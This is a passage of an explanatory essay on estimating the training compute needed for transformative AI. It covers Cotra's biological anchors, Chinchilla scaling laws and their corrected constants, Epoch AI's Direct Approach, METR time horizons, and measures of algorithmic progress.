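Cotra gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough with 2020 methods, though she could understand someone putting the chance at one in three. Her main evidence is that simple versions of this training method had already produced many useful abilities, especially with language. She also checks the framework against animals. By her conversion, the largest models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she found "not obviously inconsistent" with what the models could do. This test is weak because nobody has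 a good way to compare a language model's abilities with an animal's.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky responds to the common objection that AI systems only match patterns and will never truly understand anything without a fundamentally new approach. He doubts that understanding clearly differs from very good pattern recognition, and says that people who insist it does have a poor record of predicting what will be difficult for AI. He adds that even if AI needs breakthroughs, researchers have decades to make them.

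His last point supports the date forecast but not the compute figure. Cotra estimates the compute needed with 2020 methods. If a transformative model needs an idea from 2035, any amount of compute might not be enough with 2020 methods, even if the model is built by the forecast date.

### Horizon length

Horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Someone learning to balance a pole on their hand finds out in less than a second, while someone learning to run a company may need months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch AI researcher, uses these two tasks to show that horizons can differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

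Cotra considers horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Her short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, her medium range up to 12 days, and her long range up to 32 years. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so this choice alone can change the estimate by a factor of a billion.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills on the job about as fast as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write such an efficient learning method by hand. Instead, they would have to train the model to be a good learner (*meta-learning*). To tell which of two models learns better, they would have to let both learn something for a long time. Evolution selected among learners over whole generations, so the natural first guess for the horizon is months or years.

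She also has several reasons to expect shorter ones:

- People can reward good steps along the way, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth instead of waiting for the dentist's report.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and put them together into long ones.
- Skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones.
- The long-term part of a skill may be simple, and so need few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned to win with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game takes about twenty. Its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

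Most real jobs mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the rest goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of more than 100,000, and she had no good evidence for either share.

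Later work favors a shorter horizon but hasn't provided a reliable way to measure it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that using a task's full length in the formula would overestimate the training compute, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training. This supports the idea that training on short tasks transfers to longer ones, but it doesn't show how far, because all of these tasks are much shorter than running a company.

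### As many parameters as the genome has bytes

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, each of which grew a brain, instead of adjusting the brain's synapses one by one. A genome is much smaller than a brain, so if researchers could do the same, they would need to find only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the genome. The model would still run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, and each training example would last between one and 32 years.

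Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a network. It would have to use each parameter millions of times a second, far more than ordinary networks do. Designing one would require knowing how a small set of instructions can build a mind, which is close to knowing how to write the program by hand. She finds it more plausible to interpret the network as an ordinary one and the size of the genome as an indication of how many of its training examples have to be long.

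She tests both versions with a smaller problem, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a model running at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about a tenth of her figure for a mouse, and a horizon of one hour. With an ordinary network's 3 × 10⁹ parameters, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so it isn't surprising that nobody had done it. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours. If 7.5 × 10⁸ examples were enough, the cost would be under $3 million:

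10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Researchers had tried meta-learning without getting close to this, so Cotra lowered the anchor's weight to 10%. The test is good because it uses the same premise at a scale people could afford, but it relies on the guess that a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could learn the games at all.

### All the nervous systems in history

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all nervous systems at a typical moment. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the second number she uses nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. There are about 10²¹ of them, and she assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOP/s:

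10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to that post, argues that the figure is meaningless because the computation inside individual nematodes has nothing to do with how humans evolved. But Cotra uses today's nematodes only as stand-ins for our early ancestors, most of whom were probably tiny. The figure is still too high as an estimate of what evolution needed to produce us, because 10²¹ is the number of nematodes of every species, and the selection that led to humans acted only on our own ancestors, who must have been far fewer.

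The researcher Nuño Sempere raises the opposite objection, that the total leaves out the animals' environment. A simulated worm needs things to sense, eat and flee from, and simulating those also takes FLOP. Cotra expects an environment to take much less compute than the model that learns in it. This is clearly true for a language model, whose environment is only text, but less clear for a simulation of evolution.

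The compute needed to simulate the environment depends heavily on the level of detail. As a rough calculation, suppose we double the total by adding 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the environment. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so each square meter gets 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which might be enough for simple physics. But each worm gets only 10,000 FLOP/s. If each worm instead needs surroundings that take 10¹¹ FLOP/s to simulate, less than many video games use, the total rises to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the compute needed for the environment in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, but gave up because they couldn't make progress.

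They instead estimated an upper limit from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. Converting this energy to FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. But Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. At the brain's efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 20 watts, all that energy over 600 million years would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their much lower limit, and its reliability, must therefore depend on a further assumption, such as counting only the tiny share of sunlight that ends up feeding animals.

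Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. The estimate covers one successful run, and no one could make an estimate on a planet where intelligence never evolved. If most runs fail, repeating the process might take many attempts.

Cotra still thinks 10⁴¹ is more likely to be too high than too low. Population sizes in evolution weren't set to save computation, and survival was often a poor signal of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die by accident. Engineers could use smaller populations and fairer tests. By her method, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, but AlphaStar learned far more than animals could evolve in that time. Karnofsky also calls the anchor very conservative, because machine learning improves a system much faster than natural selection does.

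These replies are persuasive about particular skills but less so about general intelligence, because they depend on engineers knowing which tests to set. If engineers choose the wrong tests, a cleaner signal only produces the wrong result faster.

### What the average means

When the anchors are ordered from least to most compute, their weights add up to 35% through the genome anchor and 65% through the medium-horizon anchor. The median of the combined estimate therefore falls in the medium-horizon anchor, around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten points out that removing the other anchors would hardly change the forecast, because the high and low ones cancel out.

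*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and their errors are independent, but each anchor assumes a different explanation of where intelligence comes from, and at most one can be right. If an economist predicted 2.5% growth but also gave a 10% chance that the Second Coming would end all work and a 10% chance that aliens would share their technology, the two extremes might cancel out, but you would be less inclined to trust the 2.5%.

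The middle of Cotra's distribution comes mostly from the weights she chose, though the comparison is too harsh, since none of her anchors is that absurd. The three neural network anchors also aren't independent. They share the same brain estimate, factor of ten and formula for the number of examples, so a mistake in any of these would move all three.

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint is that nobody can make good estimates for a process they don't understand, and that researchers would probably find a different design first. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make. Epoch AI describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force approach, which makes the compute it requires a soft upper limit. This is a reasonable reading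 of the report, though the limit holds only if the brute-force approach would work.

### The anchors that training runs have passed

Training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, when Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 500 lifetimes of brain computation by the estimate given earlier, and GPT-6 Astra took about 940 in 2026. The GPT-6 Astra figure is close to the 10²⁷ FLOP that Cotra got by multiplying a lifetime by 1,000.

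GPT-6 Astra's training used a tenth as many operations as her final lifetime figure of 10²⁸. But that figure assumes 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms have since made each operation worth at least ten times as much, the model has passed that figure too. The other five anchors are much higher, and even the short-horizon median is 10,000 times the compute that GPT-6 Astra used.

PaLM's training compute roughly matched a child's 10²⁴ FLOP, but PaLM didn't transform the economy, so that much compute isn't enough with any method that works about as well as PaLM's. Cotra expected this, which is why she added the factor of 1,000. A better method might still need only 10²⁴ FLOP.

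Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. By February 2026, models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, without being transformative. But METR measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the experience in one training example. Her short-horizon anchor predicts what would happen after about 10³¹ FLOP of training, and nobody has trained a model with that much compute. If anything, METR's results support short horizons, because language models learn in large part by predicting the next token, one of the shortest horizons there is, and they can now do work that takes people hours.

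The models of 2026 are a better test of the assumption about size. Developers keep the sizes of their leading models secret, but a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹² FLOP to read as much as a person reads in a second. Cotra's conversion gives a mouse's brain about the same compute per second. Even a model ten times larger would have only a thousandth of the running compute she assumed. Yet OpenAI's models have settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Thinking for longer before answering adds to the compute these models use on a hard problem, but it doesn't make the network bigger.

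Cotra wrote that the lifetime anchor might be right if the model ran at only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second and learned from examples lasting one to ten seconds. She thought this unlikely because it would mean our architectures are much more efficient than the brain's. Today's language models fit that description better than they fit any of the anchors she gave more weight.

It is hard to check quickly whether these models are also transformative. Cotra's definition depends on economic growth, so if a model released in September 2026 met it, 2027 would be the first full year of growth figures that could show this.

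## Extrapolating from models already trained

An alternative to biological anchors is to train many small models and measure how error falls as model size increases. Researchers fit a curve to these results, called a scaling law, and extend it to sizes nobody has tried to estimate the training compute needed. A scaling law describes only models built and trained like those it was fitted to, so the estimate assumes a particular design.

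### Four hundred small models

The error on the curve is usually the *loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.9 means the right token typically got a probability of about 15%, since e^−1.9 ≈ 0.15. The loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every token with certainty.

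The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which no amount of training removes. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Their sum is the *excess loss*.

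Training compute is about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They extended the trend in the best sizes to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher and nearly 200 times the largest of the nine. The trend predicted that the best model for that budget would be a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on at least four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It correctly answered 67.5% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage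 points above Gopher's score.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had used an earlier law to advise developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2-fold, and they traced much of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which had used the same training length for every model and mostly very small models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that following the newer advice takes 1.75 times less compute to reach the same loss for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times less for one on the scale of PaLM. Both laws described transformers, so knowing that a future system will be a transformer isn't enough to estimate its compute.

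### One prediction made twice

We can use the formula to predict the loss of the model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens from the first section, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The constants from Hoffmann and colleagues are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, which give:

1.693 + 0.075 + 0.081 ≈ 1.85

These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original results from a published graph by converting the color of each dot back into a loss. They dropped five outliers and refitted the same formula, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

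| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Predicted loss | 1.85 | 1.93 |
| Extra compute needed to halve the excess loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The original team's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also produced implausibly narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also introduced error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

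Correcting the constants did not change the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants imply about 70 for a model of Chinchilla's size, but its builders used 20, following their other methods. The corrected constants also give about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that this guidance is robust. The fit is therefore more reliable for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data than for estimating the compute needed to reach a very low loss, where the two sets of constants diverge.

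### How far the curve can be followed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a famous test of extrapolation. The company trained a series of models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their losses on internal code excluded from the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on that code, and the prediction was very accurate. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of the smaller models took at most 2 × 10²¹. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

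The result depends on the kind of curve used. OpenAI's curve, like the Chinchilla formula, included a constant for the loss that can't be removed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies without this constant report that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the constant falls as compute to the power −0.154. The 2020 law had no constant, and extending it to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives a loss of 1, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives a loss above 1.69 for any amount of compute. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the two laws used different text, but a curve that approaches zero gives a finite compute estimate for any target loss, even one that no model could reach.

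Quite different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as one of the challenges of estimating scaling laws. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a version that links the effects of parameters and data. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explains 99.5% of the variation, yet its errors are three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When it is fitted to an L-shaped selection of those runs, its errors far outside the range are four times as large as with the full set. The linked version has about a sixth of the error in that case, but hardly any advantage when fitted to the full set.

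### From loss to ability

People buy models for what they can do, which is hard to predict from loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. With either set of constants, 70 times the compute cuts the excess loss roughly in half. You couldn't tell from that reduction that GPT-4 would score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, when GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%.

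Small changes in loss can produce large changes in a test score. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it about 36% of the time. Someone who had tested only the weaker model might conclude that the problem was out of reach.

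OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

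The method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. This seriously limits its use for estimating the compute an unbuilt system would need. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

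### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed interpreting a model's loss without a benchmark, by asking how much of the model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it from a human's. Epoch AI, where they worked, calls this the Direct Approach because it replaces biological anchors with measurements of actual models.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each token is to come from a human and from the model. Every token is then a small piece of evidence. On average, each token of human text provides as much evidence against the model as the model's excess loss. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence for the right answer is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2 ≈ 1.76, and

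tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / excess loss

With the original constants, our example model has an excess loss of 0.157, so an ideal judge would identify it after about 11 tokens. Human judges notice much less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number of tokens by a slowdown factor, which Epoch AI estimated at about 53 by polling its staff. A person would therefore need around 600 tokens.

The next step is to choose how much text the model must write while still passing for human. Epoch AI used the length of a scientific paper as a guide, since it expected AI that could automate research to transform the economy. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. For a human judge to need that many tokens to tell the model's writing from a person's, the excess loss must be 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017.

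Finally, the scaling law gives the compute. If developers divide a budget C in the best way between parameters and text, the original constants give

excess loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^−0.155

which reaches 0.017 at about 10³¹ FLOP. That happens to be Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. The corrected constants give 2 × 10²⁹, about 70 times less.

The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses about how perceptive judges are and how long the text must be. With the original constants, making judges ten times more perceptive or the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by almost three million. Barnett and Besiroglu's own middle guess for the length was about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers, which raises the requirement to about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Their ranges for these two guesses alone spread the middle 80% of the answers over about 18 orders of magnitude. They had criticized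 Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20, though their range has the advantage that experiments could narrow it. They suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to judge quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go and comparing its answers with the compute that successful programs used.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound because a model doesn't have to imitate people to do their work. A Go program, for example, can play brilliantly in a style no human would use. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result well as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. Epoch AI calls it a soft bound and lowers it to get a central estimate. It multiplies the bound's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by five sevenths, a fraction chosen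 by judgment, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

Events since 2023 support the idea that imitating human experts is harder than doing their work. By the original formula, a human judge could identify a model trained with GPT-6 Astra's compute as a machine after about 1,300 tokens. Better algorithms have probably raised that number, but OpenAI's models have already proved theorems that specialists didn't expect to see proved, without having to write papers that could pass for a mathematician's.

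### Does passing for human mean being as good?

The Direct Approach relies on the premise that a model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. The argument is that if the model had a weakness, a judge could use it to tell the two apart.

This works much less well for a human judge than for an ideal one. A judge who uses only one part in 53 of the evidence lets a model accumulate 0.017 × 5,600 ≈ 93 units of excess loss over a paper. Suppose the model writes exactly like a scientist except at certain decisive points, where the scientist always chooses correctly and the model guesses between two options. Each guess adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units, so the model could make about 130 such guesses per paper, half of them wrong, and still meet the standard. A careful referee would look for these mistakes, but the slowdown factor discounts them as much as any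 other evidence.

You could make the bound safe by using the ideal judge, since the model could then make only two or three such guesses per paper. But the requirement would rise to 10⁴² FLOP with the original constants, or 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP with the corrected ones. Both are too high to be very useful.

A scientific paper also reports work done outside the text. A model might learn to describe an experiment that nobody performed so convincingly that no judge could detect the fraud from the text, but replacing the scientist would require doing the experiment. And because the scaling law was fitted to ordinary internet text, the model learns to write mostly like people who are not scientists.

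The method requires an excess loss of 0.017, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E, so measuring a model's loss couldn't show whether it had reached the target. If E also includes errors that this kind of transformer can never eliminate, such as those caused by losing information from many pages earlier, the true excess would never get that low. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated during training. At 10³¹ FLOP, it is best to train a model with 87 trillion parameters on 22 quadrillion tokens, more than 15,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

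### The price of a test score

Others have started from a target score and estimated what reaching it would take. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, at Baidu, did this for five tasks in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019). They assumed that error falls as a power of the amount of training data. For image recognition the exponent was −0.309, so cutting the error from 19.4% to 5%, a factor of 3.9, takes 3.9^(1/0.309) ≈ 80 times as many images. They then estimated how large the model must be and how long a single chip would take to go through the data once.

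| Task | Error in 2019 | Target | Growth in data | Parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100-fold | 24 billion | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971-fold | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750-fold | 19 billion | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33-fold | 727 million | 93 days |
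| Image recognition | 19.4% | 5% | 81-fold | 732 million | 84 days |

(A nat is the unit of loss used above, and a bit is 0.69 nats.)

We can roughly check the character estimate against Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 per token. If a token averages four characters, that is about 0.7 bits per character, which matches the target. At the speed Hestness and colleagues assumed, 9,600 years of computing is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Chinchilla used 6 × 10²³. Their estimate was about seven times too high, which is good given that Chinchilla was built three years later and used a different architecture. They had assumed recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. The comparison is loose because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

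Their image estimate of about 10²⁰ FLOP per pass, or 10²² if training takes a hundred passes, looks too low. A year later the best image classifier, Google's NoisyStudent, had 480 million parameters, two-thirds as many as they had projected for the target. Its training took up to 10²³ FLOP, and it still got 11.5% of images wrong. But NoisyStudent used a different design, and no one had trained their network on the 103 million labeled images they specified.

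*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), the source of those figures for NoisyStudent, also estimates the compute needed to reach the same 5% target by another method. It collects results from 1,058 papers and fits curves to error and compute across many published models. The target takes about 10²⁸ FLOP if compute grows as a power of performance, and 10³⁶ if it grows exponentially. The two curves fit past results about equally well, but for a 1% error rate they give 10³⁷ and 10¹²⁹ FLOP.

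Within about a year of each other, two teams estimated the compute needed for the same image recognition target at 10²² FLOP and at 10²⁸ FLOP or more. Hestness and colleagues tracked one architecture as its training data grew. Thompson and colleagues tracked a whole field as its designs changed, so their estimate includes all the compute that researchers used inefficiently. They also derived a theoretical best case, in which compute grows only as the fourth power of performance. In that case, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 28 times as much compute, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

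The larger amounts of compute were meant to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and nobody was expected to pay for them. The largest known training run of 2026 used only a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP, so nobody has tested that figure by training a model with that much compute.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, applied a similar method to AGI. He took a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a stand-in for AGI and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of two existing models. The curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP, but he had already estimated that one of the two models, Anthropic's Claude 4.1, was at 10²⁵, so the result mostly repeats his own input. He also used Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for compute, but that exponent applies to the number of parameters, and the one for compute is less than half as large.

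GPT-6 Astra has since used over 90 times the compute that Shukla associated with AGI. Unless AGI arrived around 2025, a multiple-choice exam is a poor proxy for it. Shukla himself didn't think that larger language models would lead to AGI. He concluded from the flattening curve that extra compute was producing smaller and smaller improvements. But scores can't go above 100%, so they have to flatten near the top even if the models keep improving at everything else.

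### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has no such ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how time horizon depends on training compute when the algorithms stay the same. It uses two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. It estimates most of their time horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks.

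On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. After each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, which was too little for the large ones. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much compute each model would have needed if its makers had divided it optimally between model size and training data. Using these estimates raised the share explained to 94.9%.

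The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Going from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a month of 20 working days would need about 700 times as much compute if algorithms did not improve.

This is the most useful of these relationships for an unbuilt system, because it connects compute to something like a job. But it is based on only two model families, and the adjusted data still curve slightly. A curve fits better than a straight line, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and would mean that long tasks need more compute. METR's tasks are also mainly software tasks, so the slope may differ for other work.

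### Paying in training or in use

All these estimates give one figure for training, but developers can trade training compute against the compute needed to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies that expect many users train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

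According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, the lowest loss achievable with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP comes from training a model with 240 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters can reach the same loss after 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 50% more training compute, but the smaller model uses less than half as much compute for each token it generates, so it uses less overall after generating about 11 trillion tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters would need ten times the original training compute to reach that loss, and a model with fewer than 35 billion couldn't reach it with any amount of text.

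Developers can also let a model work longer on each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries again before it replies, and every token adds to the compute needed to run it. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has a 1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem in one attempt of 10,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If its attempts are independent, 300 of them give it a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once and take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is a small amount of compute for one important problem. For a billion problems, the total is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train the model, and training a better one would probably take less compute.

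Reinforcement learning moves some of this work back into training, so that the model later needs fewer attempts or makes better use of a long one. If our example model makes a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each, writing them takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and learning from all of them takes another 6 × 10²⁴. This more than doubles its training compute, but the Chinchilla formula has no term for it, because the formula predicts only how well a model continues ordinary text. This omission mattered little for GPT-4, whose exam results OpenAI attributed mainly to the first stage of training, but it matters much more for models that learn to reason in the second stage.

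Both methods work best when something can check the answers. A computer can test a program or verify a formal proof thousands of times a day, so a developer can use compute for repeated attempts during training, after release, or both. A model can also write 300 business plans, but there is no quick way to tell which one is good.

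## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

A scaling law describes one way of building and training a model, but developers keep finding better ways. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching some test score took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 and 10²³ FLOP in 2022, training became ten times as efficient in two years. Despite its name, algorithmic progress also includes improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the recent gain.

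### A unit with a date

Effective compute expresses this gain as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Effective compute figures need a reference year, as inflation-adjusted prices do. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10²⁸ "2020 FLOP", the amount a developer limited to 2020 methods would need to get the same result. Measured against the methods of its own year, the same run counts as only 10²⁶ FLOP.

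Cotra's anchors are in 2020 FLOP, so the real compute they imply shrinks every year. Her short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, the requirement after t years is 10³¹ / rᵗ:

| Year | FLOP needed at 3× a year | FLOP needed at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³¹ | 10³¹ |
| 2023 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ |
| 2026 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ |

After six years, the two answers differ by a factor of about 1,400. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifteenth of the first answer for 2026 and 94 times the second. The model has passed this anchor only if efficiency has grown by more than about 4.7× a year since 2020. Forecast dates also depend on this rate, and assuming too low a rate may have made Cotra's dates more than a decade too late.

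The same unit can measure all the world's AI hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth rates given earlier for computing per dollar (1.5×) and investment (2.5×) by 3× for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25×, which they round down to 10× a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade. They warn that the uncertainties multiply too. If algorithms improved 10× a year instead of 3×, the product would be 37.5×.

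### Estimates from 1.7 to 60 times a year

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Efficiency therefore improved by about 1.7× a year, doubling every 16 months, which is the rate *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses as its historical example.

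Language models have no single target that researchers have used for as long, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency also improves with time. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 90% range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, or a gain of 64× to 1.5× a year.

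The fit assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

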